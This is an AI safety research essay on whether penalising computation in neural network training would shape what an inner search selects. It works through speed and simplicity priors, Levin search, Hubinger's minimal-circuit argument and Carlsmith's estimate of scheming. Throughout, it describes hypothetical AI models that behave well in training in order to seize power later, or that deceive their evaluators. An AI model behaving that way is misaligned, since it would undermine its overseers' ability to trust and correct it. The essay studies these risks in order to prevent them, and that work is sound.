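# Does human science show what search inside a neural network will prefer? The differences and how much they matter

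## The argument from human science and the terms it uses

An inductive bias is the tendency of a learning process to settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well. A simplicity bias favours solutions with short descriptions, however much computation they take to run. A speed bias favours solutions that take little computation to run, even if their descriptions are long. Developers can push the training of neural networks some way towards speed, and some AI safety researchers hope that doing so would stop training from producing certain dangerous kinds of model. That hope depends partly on whether a network trained this way would also favour answers that take little computation when it searches through possible answers itself.

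Human science looks like a case where brains that should favour fast computation arrived at theories that are short to write but very hard to compute. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger observes that the brain can quickly access a huge store of memory but is slow at calculations whose steps must be done in sequence. Storing facts is therefore easier for it than long chains of calculation, so what it learns should lean heavily towards speed. Yet the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, fits on a single page in its compact form, while quantum mechanics is notoriously hard to simulate. Physicists use much faster approximations, but they do not take them for the fundamental laws.

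The puzzle also appears outside AI. An essay in the journal Inference notes that perceiving more of the world takes energy and may not lead to more offspring, and so describes it as odd that selection favoured a species able to create quantum mechanics. This puzzle is about ability and leaves open what scientists prefer once they have it. The record on preference is mixed. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) points out that scientists sometimes chose the more complex theory when it made calculation easier, and argues that people favour simple hypotheses only when these are also easier to process.

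### Selection of a network and selection inside it

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model may have a trillion of them. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers, so it takes roughly as much computation on an easy input as on a hard one. A language model makes one forward pass for each word or piece of a word it produces, so a model that first writes out its working (a chain of thought) makes many passes for a single answer. Gradient descent is the standard way to train such a network. A program works out, for every parameter, which small change would have reduced the error on the latest examples, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many times.

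Training may produce a network that contains an inner search, a process that considers or constructs candidate answers, plans or hypotheses and selects among them by some criterion. Hubinger described this in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021): the model looks over a large space of things, and the criterion by which it picks among them becomes "an objective of sorts". He expects training to produce such models because search is fairly simple and works on problems that the training data did not cover. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 essay that is more hopeful about speed biases than Hubinger is, describes search as a way to shorten a model's description by using more time, whereas a table with the right output for every input is quick to use but very long to write down.

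Gradient descent selects a network, and the network's inner search selects an answer. Saying that either one "prefers" something means only that it selects that thing more often. Inheritance here means that a speed bias acting on the network also governs what the inner search selects. Researchers writing about deceptive AI describe the difficulty of securing inheritance as the difficulty of "forwarding" a guarantee, a phrase from Hubinger's earlier essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*.

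### The two biases as formulas

Hubinger gives an example in which a simplicity bias and a speed bias favour very different algorithms. A model has to predict the motion of perfect spheres bouncing around in a box, and in the training data the spheres mostly collide with near neighbours. The simplicity bias favours one general rule for a collision between any two spheres. The speed bias favours checking only near neighbours for collisions, which takes much less computation but fails as soon as the spheres start to mix.

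Algorithmic information theory makes this exact. Fix a universal computer, one that can run any program written as a string of zeros and ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s, converts length into a weight:

weight of program p = 2^(−length of p)

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. The probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with it. The formula doesn't include running time, so a program that takes a billion years has the same weight as one of the same length that finishes at once.

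Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, brings time in. For an object x it is the smallest value, over all programs that print x, of

length of p + log₂(running time of p)

The same conversion turns this measure into the weight 2^(−length) ÷ time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) build a theory of prediction on that weight in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. They prove that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, and that in the long run only the fastest programs for a sequence contribute to the prediction.

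The two rules can rank the same programs differently. Suppose program A is 100 bits long and takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion), while program B does the same job with 130 bits in 2^5 steps (32). By length alone, A outweighs B by a factor of 2^30, or roughly a billion. Levin's measure is 140 for A and 135 for B, so B outweighs A by a factor of 32.

The logarithm keeps the penalty for time mild, since doubling a program's running time counts against it only as much as adding one bit of code. A millionfold slowdown counts as about 20 bits. Levin's formula therefore combines a bias towards short programs with a bias towards fast ones, as does nearly everything called a speed prior. Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version of 2002 is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to 2^(−2 × length) ÷ time, which counts length twice. Some such mixture is hard to avoid. Unlimited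 numbers of programs can share the same running time, so time alone does not yield a probability distribution over them, and Hubinger adds that a strong enough speed bias selects a lookup table that has memorised the data. In practice, the result depends on how many extra bits of description a given saving in time can offset. Levin's formula sets one rate, but nobody has measured the rate for real training.

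These formulas describe ideal learners rather than gradient descent, and Solomonoff's version is not computable. A commenter on Hubinger's essay objected that ideas drawn from programs fit large, randomly initialised networks badly, and that what matters is how likely a circuit is to be present at the start of training. The formulas are best read as definitions of "simple" and "fast", and we need experiments to learn how actual networks behave.

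### A cap on computation and a price on it

"Limited computation" can mean a cap or a penalty, and much of the argument depends on which is meant. A compute cap has no effect until the process reaches it, and then rules out everything beyond it. A compute penalty applies to every extra step. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define a measure of each kind. Levin's Kt uses a penalty, while K^t uses a cap and is the length of the shortest program that prints a string x within a number of steps fixed in advance. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) still distinguishes the two.

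Lu and Oliveira's example of prime numbers shows why it matters how running time is counted. The fastest known method that is guaranteed to produce an n-bit prime without using randomness takes about 2^(n/2) steps. The length of its program grows only as the logarithm of n, so by length alone the prime it prints is very simple. Levin's measure adds about n/2 bits for the running time. A cap of, say, n³ steps excludes the program entirely once n is large, however short it is. But the cap doesn't change the simplicity bias among programs that finish within it, so the shortest of them is still preferred, even if it runs close to the limit.

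A forward pass caps the computation a network can do, but ordinary training doesn't reward the network for leaving layers unused. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, makes nearly the same distinction for AI safety, between limiting computation and penalising its use. A max speed prior favours the program with the least computation available on any one input, while an average-case speed prior favours the program that uses the least on average over the training tasks. Only the average-case prior penalises a program that uses its spare capacity to misbehave when the task is easy. To implement such a penalty, he suggests attaching an output to each layer and rewarding the network for answering early, or letting it run repeatedly and penalising it for the number of runs.

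A cap does exert some pressure below the limit when the task is hard enough. If a problem needs every layer, a step spent on anything else displaces a useful one and makes the answer worse. This pressure disappears on inputs that leave layers to spare.

### The inference in numbered steps

Hubinger supplies most of the parts of an argument from human science to neural networks, but in separate places and for separate purposes. His remark about the Standard Model is about which bias would predict physics best, and does not directly address what scientists select. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, so this report assembles it below from its parts.

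1. Natural selection shaped the human brain under limits on energy and time, and so favoured cheap computation.
2. Scientists, who think with such brains, search among theories, and they often choose one with a short statement even when a rival would be quicker to compute with.
3. So a selection process with a speed bias has produced at least one kind of searcher with a simplicity bias.
4. The training of a neural network can also favour cheap computation, especially if developers penalise computation on purpose.
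5. A network that comes out of such training may contain an inner search.
6. The two cases do not differ in anything that helped to bring about the human result.
7. Therefore the network's inner search may select simple answers over cheap ones.

Each premise can be challenged. Endress's evidence bears on premise 2. Premises 1 and 4 need to be about the same kind of limit, because a brain that uses more resources for every extra bit of thinking is under a different pressure from a network with a fixed number of layers. The argument depends most on premise 6, the step where arguments from analogy are usually weakest.

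The conclusion also comes in three strengths, which need different amounts of evidence. The possibility claim is that a process which favours using little computation can produce a searcher which does not. One sound example would establish this, so a critic has to show that human science is not such an example. The tendency claim is that such a process usually does produce one. Human science is weak evidence for this because it is one case, in one species, and human brains spend most of their time on things other than physics. The tendency claim therefore needs a reason why searches in general should come to favour simplicity. Hubinger's reason, which does not depend on the history of science, is that simple algorithms are the easiest to specify, so a search that has to be quick will probably find them first.

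The safety claim is that developers therefore cannot rely on penalising computation in training to prevent scheming, which means behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. This claim also needs the premise that a search which selects for simplicity is likely to find something that schemes, as Hubinger believes. Physicists' preference for short equations is not evidence for or against that premise. What else the safety claim needs depends on what "rely on" means. If it means having a guarantee, a real possibility of failure is enough to support the claim. If it means lowering the odds of scheming, the possibility claim has little bearing, and the safety claim needs something like the tendency claim.

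### The speed argument against scheming

This matters only if someone hopes to get safety from speed, and there is a respectable case for that hope. In *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has gone through standard training on varied, long real-world tasks. One of his reasons for comfort is that a schemer has to do extra thinking. It must work out that good behaviour in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the moment to break away has come, although its overseers may be setting traps. If it also sabotages work in the meantime, it has to cover its tracks.

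However, a schemer may need only a very simple goal, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a motive to behave well in training. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs a more specific goal. Simplicity in this debate usually refers to the length of the code for an algorithm, as Carlsmith notes of Hubinger's usage.

Carlsmith then makes a rough comparison of the two. Take a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 steps that must happen one after another for each input. Suppose the decision to play along with training takes at least ten of those steps, and the network does nothing useful for its score until it has finished them. Ten out of 10,000 is 0.1 per cent of the computation. He also assumes that representing a concept such as honesty, or pointing at one already there, takes at most a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001 per cent. Simplicity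 would matter more than speed only if saving 0.0001 per cent of the parameters outweighed losing 0.1 per cent of the computation, a share a thousand times as large. He finds this hard to believe, and harder still if the saving is nearer a hundred parameters, as some of his other estimates suggest.

The two percentages measure different things, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't show which matters more unless we can convert one into the other. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and lists several ways it could fail. A network might do the scheming in parallel with useful work, in which case the ten steps would displace nothing. With some form of memory, it could reach the decision once and look it up afterwards, though the stored conclusion would take up room, much like an extra parameter. Networks that feed their results back into themselves don't fit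 the picture of a single pass through 1,000 layers. Carlsmith also considers slack, his word for how loosely training constrains a model's performance. Differences of 0.1 per cent may matter little compared with how much scratch space the model gets or when the developers stop training. He guesses that the speed disadvantage outweighs the simplicity benefit, and that both may be too small to matter.

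Carlsmith's ten steps are a disadvantage mainly because the network's computation is limited and it could have used those steps to improve its score. He allows that training might also favour speed for its own sake, and he thinks developers could add pressure by limiting a model's time or computation. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* goes further and argues that a well-chosen mix of biases towards speed and simplicity can largely prevent the kind of scheming that arises because a simple goal is easy to encode.

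Both arguments compare a whole network that schemes with one that does not, under a training process that penalizes each for the steps it takes. An inner search over algorithms disrupts this comparison, because training then penalizes the network for the time its search takes, and a search that stops at the first simple algorithm that works may take less time than one that continues until it finds the fastest. If that simple algorithm schemes, the speed bias has selected the network for its quick search, without regard to which algorithm the search would find. The argument from human science, if it holds, is evidence that training and an inner search do sometimes favor different things in this way.

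### When a difference between the cases matters

A difference between brains and neural networks undermines an analogy between them only if it helps cause the feature being carried over. When a liver drug is tested on mice, for example, it doesn't matter that mice have tails and people do not, but a difference in the enzyme that breaks the drug down may make the trial worthless. The feature here is the gap between what selection favoured in human brains and what scientists select among theories. The test used throughout is whether that gap would have been smaller, or absent, in people who lacked the thing that networks lack.

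Culture may explain why human science prefers short theories. Scientists have to teach their theories and write them down, and short theories are easier to pass on than long ones. If the preference comes from this process, premise 3 wrongly attributes to the brain an effect of schools and journals, and human science gives no reason to expect the same preference in a network with nothing comparable. But the difference in culture doesn't matter if individual minds already lean towards simplicity before anyone teaches them anything.

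Another difference is the amount of computation available. A physicist can use a simple theory that takes a lot of computation to apply, because she has years, paper and a computer. An inner search confined to one forward pass may be unable to run such a theory at all. This would matter a great deal if the theory takes a million steps to apply, but very little if it takes fifty.

How directly selection acts on thinking may also matter. Natural selection acted on survival and reproduction, and not directly on which theories of particles people chose. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter that contributed to an answer, including the parameters that make up the search. If the gap in humans opened because selection was so remote, closer supervision might close it in a network. It might do so usually but not always, in which case the tendency claim would be false but the possibility claim would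 still hold.

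## The case that the human example carries over

What selection favoured in brains differs from what scientists prefer, and the cause may also apply to neural networks. The best-developed candidate explanation is that looking for the answer that runs fastest is usually not the fastest way to find an answer that works. Hubinger set this out in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, in response to a question from Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who guided the work at OpenAI.

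Christiano had asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a program that has its own goal, performs well because doing so serves that goal, and may stop performing well when conditions change. He suspected that it could not, because a smaller circuit could skip the daemon's reasoning about whether to predict well and always do so. But he had no proof, and he expected one to be difficult, because a daemon's reasoning might be so mixed into its useful work that no efficient procedure could remove it.

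### The minimal-circuit argument

A circuit in this sense is a set of simple logic gates wired without loops. Every gate runs each time the circuit processes an input, so the number of gates measures how much computation each run takes. The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates that still does the task well enough, and Hubinger uses it as a stand-in for the fastest program. He calls a model "deceptive" if it does well in training and then fails harmfully on other inputs, whether or not it is scheming.

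The argument starts with a varied set of tasks, such as classifying an image given some labelled pictures of birds, or given some labelled X-rays. Each task has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and a probability distribution over starting states. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and its value on a task is its expected total reward. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit to reach an average value of B over all the tasks works by learning, meaning that it searches for a policy that does well on the given task and then runs that policy. He also assumes that on at least one task, the search finds a deceptive policy.

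He then merges the tasks into one. The merged task begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random, each with the same probability, and from then on the drawn task's own rules and rewards apply. The value of a policy on the merged task is therefore its average value on the original ones:

value on the merged task = (sum of values on the original tasks) ÷ (number of tasks)

So a circuit reaches B on the merged task exactly when it averages B over the set. The circuit that learns is therefore the minimal circuit for both requirements. The merged task includes the situations in which this circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy, so this single task has a deceptive minimal circuit. Even if the fastest model that does no learning is safe, a fast model that learns may find an unsafe one.

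The proof is short because nearly all of the conclusion follows directly from the two assumptions. A commenter pointed out that it uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other yes-or-no property of policies. The useful property for the argument from human science is slowness. If the smallest learning circuit sometimes finds and runs a slower policy than it needs, then some single task has a minimal circuit that does the same. Hubinger agreed that the proof generalises, though he would be less confident of the assumptions for other properties. The assumptions look easier to grant for slowness than for deception, because accepting that a hurried search may return a slow program doesn't require any view about the program's goals.

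Hubinger uses human practice to support the first assumption. He thinks it plausible that some form of machine learning is the fastest way to solve every task like image classification, because "that's what we do". Engineers who want a program that recognises birds collect pictures and train a model rather than write out rules about beaks.

Hubinger cautions that the example does not straightforwardly generalise to real machine learning systems, because gradient descent does not produce minimal circuits and developers do not select networks by gate count alone. He concludes that penalising computation may still be part of a way to keep models safe, but cannot be the whole of it. To show that learning could arise inside a network without anyone asking for it, he cites Ortega and colleagues, who wrote that this can happen spontaneously when a system has limited capacity and its data come from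 a single source. A commenter doubted that this was relevant, since the result shows only that training on one source can be equivalent to training on several, not whether the trained model itself searches. Hubinger accepted this reading of the proof, but took from the work the broader point that a model can learn a learning algorithm when nobody has set it a learning task. He counts any learning algorithm as a kind of search.

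### Why not hard-code the answer?

Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument for a newsletter on AI alignment, was not convinced by the first assumption. People train image classifiers because they cannot write a program that recognises images directly. If they had such a program, running it would be faster than training a model first. Engineering practice therefore shows which method is fast for someone who lacks the answer, whereas the minimal circuit is by definition the smallest that exists, whether or not anybody could find it. Shah added that the usual reason for optimism, that a smaller circuit can always leave out superfluous reasoning about deception, also implies that a smaller circuit can leave out the search and contain only its result. For a set of tasks, the circuit could use nested conditions to identify which task it faces and then carry out the best policy for it.

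Hubinger replied that stored answers take up room. A lookup table grows with every problem added to the set, while a learning algorithm needs about the same resources for each new problem, so at some finite number of problems the table needs more resources than the algorithm. His example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent over all such functions, and a large enough finite set would probably give the same result.

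Suppose, for illustration, that each task comes with only 100 bits of training examples. A table with a row for every possible set of examples would need 2^100 rows, or more than 10^30. A learning circuit with a trillion gates would be smaller by a factor of about 10^18.

Shah conceded that a table would not work for unlimited inputs, but he still suspected that general-purpose optimisation is very inefficient on any set of inputs with a reasonable amount of structure. He had in mind a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. Ivan Vendrov has similarly argued that search is inefficient under a fixed budget. Hubinger's reply also depends on counting every gate. An ordinary computer program can store an enormous table and read only one row of it, and another commenter agreed that a table always beats learning under those conditions. A forward pass uses a fixed amount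 of computation, so it is more like a circuit in this respect.

Real solutions may mix stored answers with search. One commenter gave the example of chess endgames, where a complete table of best moves takes petabytes and a program that computes the same moves takes kilobytes. A system that had to save both time and space would probably store the most common endgames and work out the rest when they came up. It would still search in unusual cases, where its answers are also hardest for developers to anticipate.

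Shah's objection weakens the claim about minimal circuits more than the inference about trained networks. Like the engineers, gradient descent has no list of the best heuristics to copy, and it can only reach networks through a long series of small improvements. It might reach a general learning procedure well before it had built a separate heuristic for every kind of task. But long training also gives it many opportunities to replace a search with the answers the search usually returns, and the minimal-circuit argument does not show how often that happens.

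### Why a quick search finds simple algorithms

Even if a network contains a search over algorithms, something has to push that search towards simple ones. Hubinger argued that short algorithms are the easiest to find. Computer scientists have a procedure that specifies exactly how to trade off an algorithm's length against its running time.

Levin search finds an answer to any problem for which a proposed answer is easy to check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it as running every possible program in parallel, with a share of the available time that halves for each extra bit of length. The procedure checks each output and stops at the first correct one. If some program of a given length solves the problem, the total cost is at most

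2^(length) × (time to run the program and check its output)

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives a version that doesn't need to run programs in parallel. The search sets a time limit and gives each program a share of it in proportion to the program's probability. If none succeeds, it doubles the limit and starts again. Restarting wastes little time, because about half of the total goes to the last round. No program gets much more time than its initial probability warrants. Checking an answer uses up the same share, so an answer that is hard to check also counts as slow.

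Two programs invented for this report show how this affects the choice between simple and fast. Both solve the same problem, and we assume that checking takes no time. The first is 10 bits long and takes 1,000 steps. The second is 30 bits long and takes 10 steps.

| | Length | Steps per run | Approximate cost to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, slow program | 10 bits | 1,000 | 2^10 × 1,000 ≈ 1 million steps |
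| Long, fast program | 30 bits | 10 | 2^30 × 10 ≈ 10.7 billion steps |

The search finds the slow program about ten thousand times sooner and stops there. A penalty on total steps would strongly favour this outcome, because the fast program saves only 990 steps on its one run but takes billions more steps to find.

The search partly accounts for speed, since the logarithm of the computation it needs is again Levin's measure Kt. In the invented case, a hundredfold speed-up offsets between six and seven bits of length, but the fast program is twenty bits longer. With a trillionfold speed-up, the search would have favoured it. So a fast search leans towards simplicity but trades it against speed at a fixed rate, one bit for each doubling of speed. "Simple over cheap" describes the cases in which the faster program needs more extra bits than its speed offsets.

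The calculation changes if the searcher keeps the program it finds and runs it many times. The fast program takes about 10.74 billion more steps to find than the slow one, but saves 990 steps on each run. Finding it therefore reduces total computation only after about 10.8 million runs. For fewer runs, a searcher that minimises its total computation should settle for the slow program.

The results of gradient descent are reused far more than those of an inner search. A network uses its parameters on every training example, and large models see trillions of words, so a faster way of doing something common is worth a lot of training to find. An inner search that starts afresh on each input and then discards its result uses that result only once. An ordinary network's parameters stay fixed after training, so the result can last no longer than the text the model is working on. Minimizing total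 computation can therefore favor a fast network containing a search that returns slow answers.

A searcher can look for fast programs on purpose, and Hutter shows at what price. His algorithm works through mathematical proofs in order of length, looking for one which shows that some program solves the problem within a stated time. It then runs whichever program has the best proven bound so far. Its running time is at most

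5 × (proven time bound) + d × (time to compute that bound) + c

for any program with such a proof, where c and d do not depend on the input. On large enough inputs the algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, provided that the time bound is easy to compute. The trouble lies in c, which contains a factor that doubles with every bit in the length of the proof. For a proof of only 100 bits, far shorter than any useful one, that factor and the fixed number in front of it already come to about 10^32 steps. The search through proofs is the same for every input, so an algorithm that remembers its progress pays this cost only once. But without vast numbers of later uses, no searcher under time pressure would begin.

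Hutter also proves that for any function, there is a program that is nearly as short as the shortest one provably equivalent to it and that runs within the time bound above. The program combines a short description of the problem with the search procedure. This complicates the contrast between simple and fast, because on large enough inputs a fast program need not be much longer than the shortest one. The program achieves this by containing a search, which fits Hubinger's expectation that search is a compact way to get good performance. The result has little practical use because of c, and Hutter suspects that searching for the programs that are fastest in the long run tends to find ones that are slow on inputs of ordinary size.

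How short a solution is also depends on what the searcher can already build with. Schmidhuber's system solves a series of tasks and stores each successful program. It spends half of its search time extending the latest successful program and the other half on new programs, which may copy and edit the stored ones. He first trained it on strings made of a run of 1s followed by equally many 2s, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time, for up to 30 disks. Solving the puzzle with 30 disks takes over a billion moves. An earlier solution helped the system find a piece of code that changed the probabilities of the instructions that followed, which made the search about a thousand times faster.

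A trained network would store many such pieces in its parameters. Its search would first reach algorithms that are short when built from those pieces, though they might be long by any neutral standard. If training had stored mostly fast pieces, the easiest algorithm to reach could well be fast. What counts as short depends on prior knowledge for people too, since the equations of the Standard Model fit on a page only for a reader who already has the mathematics. Levin search gives good reason to think that a searcher with limited time takes what is easy to specify, but less reason to think that a network and a physicist would find the same things easy.

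### Brains and physics

Another problem with explaining scientists' preferences by the effort of search is that it explains which theory people find first better than which one they go on believing. Physicists use their theories over and over, so by the calculation above, a faster theory should eventually be worth the effort of finding it. Yet physicists who rely on fast approximations still regard the slow, compact theory as the fundamental one.

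Hubinger's other remarks on physics give a different reason. *Musings on the Speed Prior* sets out arguments for and against speed biases, with a response to each, and the argument about physics is one of those against. It is that nature shows no sign of taking the shortcuts physicists use to approximate quantum systems, so a learner biased towards simplicity should predict the physical world better than one biased towards speed. Some would call the apparent collapse of a quantum system into one definite state a shortcut, but Hubinger answers that it is the opposite, because on the many-worlds view the universe computes every branch. That view is controversial, but the point that physical laws are compact and take a lot of computation to simulate does not depend on it.

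He answers his own argument by suggesting that what holds for fundamental physics may not hold at higher levels. Selection has made much of the world, including humans, energy-efficient, and using less energy is closely tied to using less computation. A speed bias might therefore be a good guide to how such things behave.

A search might therefore favour simple answers because they are quick to find, or because they are more often right. Hubinger's essay on minimal circuits also relies partly on the second reason. He argues that if real-world data mostly follow simple rules, a fast training procedure that works will have to select at least partly for simplicity. This reason would apply to a network whose inner search had to predict particle collisions, just as it does to human physicists, even if the network's hardware didn't resemble a brain. It is weaker for a network that mostly predicts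 what people will write or buy.

The claim that brains lean towards speed supports the other side of the debate, because it gives a reason to like speed biases. To the extent that people generalise well and have decent values, we should think well of the kind of bias that produced them. Hubinger responds that we might not like this bias at all without the many hard-coded details that give people human values. He grants that human ability is fairly good evidence that a speed-weighted learner could master complex tasks, but he finds it very unclear how much the speed weighting matters compared with everything else about the brain.

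That last doubt also affects the inference to neural networks. If some other feature of the brain, such as an inborn liking for regular patterns, explains the scientists' preference for simple theories, then training a network for speed will not reproduce that preference unless the network happens to acquire something similar. Human science shows that a speed-weighted brain can have a taste for simple theories, but not that the speed weighting helped cause it.

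In the discussion of Christiano's original question, a commenter gave a human example in which scarce computation does appear as the cause. Early humans, the commenter observed, could not have worked out from first principles how to leave the most descendants. Selection gave them goals that usually had that result in the environment of the time, such as eating tasty food and making friends. The smallest circuit that reproduced as successfully as humans would probably have the same goals built in, and it would keep pursuing them in places where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed and thought the point important. The example concerns goals, not theories, so it doesn't explain the preference for simplicity. But it weakens the hope that pressure to save computation will keep an inner search in line with the process that selected it.

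### Getting a fast searcher to look for fast things

When developers penalise computation, a network that searches for an algorithm and then uses it pays for two things:

(steps spent searching) + (number of uses) × (steps per use)

The second term favors fast algorithms somewhat, but with few uses the first term far outweighs it. Hubinger attributes his counterexample to the fact that nothing rewarded the minimal circuit for finding minimal circuits itself. If someone found a measure that did, the counterexample might fail. He calls this open problem forwarding the guarantee. More generally, each training process creates an incentive for its models to use some training process internally, and he asks which processes create an incentive to use that same process again.

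A direct approach would be to put a separate, heavy penalty on the running time of whatever the search finds. Developers would then need to distinguish the search from what it finds within the network. In a trained network the two could overlap, much as Christiano feared a daemon's reasoning might overlap with its useful work.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that the problem is probably not limited to speed. Even under a simplicity bias, the simplest search procedure might measure simplicity differently from the process that selected it. This makes a mismatch between training and inner search more likely in general, but gives little evidence about its direction. The prediction that the inner search will lean towards simplicity has to be based on how hard things are to find and how simple the world is.

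Bricman (2022), in *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice*, is more hopeful about inheritance. He notes that a speed bias is itself fast, because penalising a duration is trivial, so it might emerge by itself in a learning process that training has made fast. Levin search partly supports this, as it needs only a clock to abandon programs that run too long. But timing a program doesn't produce a faster one. After finding a tolerable answer, the search has to continue in full to learn whether a better one exists, and pressure for speed discourages that extra computation.

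In a comment on Bricman's essay, Garrett Baker noted that people can use roughly the same version of Occam's razor to understand human brains, the objects that brains design, and the physical and chemical processes that produced brains. He suggested that the bias that describes the ordinary large-scale objects of our universe may therefore reproduce itself, in that the searchers that do best under it apply the same bias in their own searches. If so, brains and their theories differ less than they seem to when brains are described as fast and theories as simple. Baker offers this as an interesting observation and gives no test of it. His candidate bias is also close to circuit size, which mixes speed with simplicity, so it offers little help to someone who hoped to pass on a bias towards speed alone.

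Christiano found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to his question, but he did not give up on penalising computation. He asked whether the danger came from selecting small circuits or only from an inner search. If selecting small circuits is harmless in itself, developers could try to get the model to use the same method whenever it searches.

He imagines a technique for training models that heavily penalises computation in one part of the model, never produces deception, and performs as well as the alternatives. Call this safe search. Suppose it produces a model that has to forecast the distant future. That model internally runs an ordinary, unsafe search for a smaller model that does well on some practice data, then reports the smaller model's forecast. A human evaluator, with AI help, has to score the forecast without waiting to see whether it comes true, and the best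 evidence available is the smaller model's record on the practice data. If the model had used safe search instead, it would have found a different smaller model with an equally good record. An evaluator who understood why safe search is safer would expect this second model's forecast to be better wherever the two disagreed. The scores would then push the model towards using safe search internally, even though no penalty on computation applied to its internal search.

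Such an evaluator has no role in the minimal-circuit argument, which scores a circuit only by the reward it earns on its tasks. Christiano's reply changes this by letting the score depend on how the model reached its answer. This works only if the evaluator can tell which kind of search the model ran, and if safe search is good enough that the model loses no accuracy by using it. Christiano called it "totally unclear" whether a bias towards speed could be applied recursively in this way, but thought it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not discourage researchers from trying.

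## The case that the human example does not carry over

Critics can reject the inference from human science in two ways. They can argue that training rarely produces an inner search, so there may be no search preferences to predict. They can also argue that comparisons with humans are weak evidence whichever conclusion they support, and that researchers should experiment on models instead.

### Programmers' time and a network's budget

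Ivan Vendrov argues against inner search in his 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He was answering a claim by Hubinger and his co-authors that training favours compact solutions, and that a search procedure with a simple objective is more compact than storing the right behaviour for every situation. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had gone further and thought we could probably rule out a loose collection of habits, each triggered by its own situation, because it would take so much longer to describe than a search.

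Vendrov suspects that this claim reflects the way people write programs. A programmer's time usually costs far more than a computer's, so programmers want short programs, which are easy to write and analyse. He argues that with no limit on computation, the shortest program is always some form of search with a simple objective. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Bogosort takes a line or two to describe, but sorting 20 items would take about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average, because that is how many possible orders they have.

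Gradient descent solves a different problem. Vendrov describes it as tuning a computation with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results, which allows at most 5 billion operations in all. A network that uses some of these to compare candidates has fewer left for a better direct method. He thinks gradient descent selects for short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to make up for this loss. He finds a "diffuse bundle of heuristics" more plausible than a search, though he admits that nobody really knows what kinds of program training selects.

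If he is right about programmers, their preference for short programs has a cause that a forward pass lacks. A programmer spends her own time finding a program and a machine's time running it. When her time is scarcer than the machine's, a short program is worth using even if it runs slowly. In a forward pass, the search and the program it finds must share the same 50 steps. The explanation also predicts that programmers will accept longer code when computer time is scarcer than their own. It fits physicists less well, since they valued compact laws long before they had machines to do the calculating.

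A tight cap also changes the result for the two invented programs in the Levin search example. The short program is easy to find but needs 1,000 steps in sequence, so it cannot finish under a cap of 50. The long one can run, but finding it took about 10.7 billion steps, more than all the operations in the pass. So gradient descent would have to find it during training and store it in the parameters, and the network would then have a fast stored answer and no search. A looser cap makes the short program usable again, and Carlsmith's example of a large network allowed for nearly 10,000 steps in sequence.

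Vendrov grants some exceptions. In mazes that change at random each time, an agent cannot memorise a route and has few shortcuts to learn, so avoiding search saves little computation. Even a slight bias towards short descriptions could then be decisive, and he expects the network to learn to search. His argument also does not cover control, in which a system measures its distance from a target and acts to reduce it. A thermostat does this without comparing alternatives, so a network could behave as though it had a goal without searching. He also accepts that evolution selected for short descriptions, because the instructions had to fit into a small genome.

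Search may pay more widely than the maze example suggests. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (mesa-optimisation is a name for inner search that training has produced) offers a toy model of when it does. The model assumes that each kind of task needs a completely different policy, so training has to divide its effort among them. An inner search can apply its full power to whichever task comes up:

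optimisation per task = (training effort left after building the search) ÷ (number of kinds of task) + (power of the inner search)

Suppose that training has 1,000 units of effort, and that a search worth 5 units on every kind of task takes 400 units to build. With ten kinds of task, each kind gets 100 units without the search and 65 with it. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 1 unit without the search and 5.6 with it. Varied training therefore favours search, and language models train on very varied text. But the formula leaves out the computation that the search uses each time it runs, which is what worries Vendrov. It also overstates the gain if different tasks can share heuristics.

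A reader asked Vendrov how his argument fitted with Hubinger's on minimal circuits. Vendrov answered that Hubinger was asking whether a penalty on computation can rule out deception in every case, while he himself was asking what happens by default. Vendrov's argument therefore weakens the tendency claim much more than the possibility claim.

### A circuit of fixed size

Belrose raised a related objection in 2024, in a debate about whether training will produce schemers. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) had attacked one of the main reasons for expecting schemers, and Hubinger defended his way of reasoning in the comments. Belrose argued that deep learning searches over the parameters of one arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time are fixed beforehand, rather than over programs or circuits of varying length. She concluded that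 Solomonoff's theory, speed priors and circuit priors (biases towards circuits with fewer gates) are all irrelevant to deep learning.

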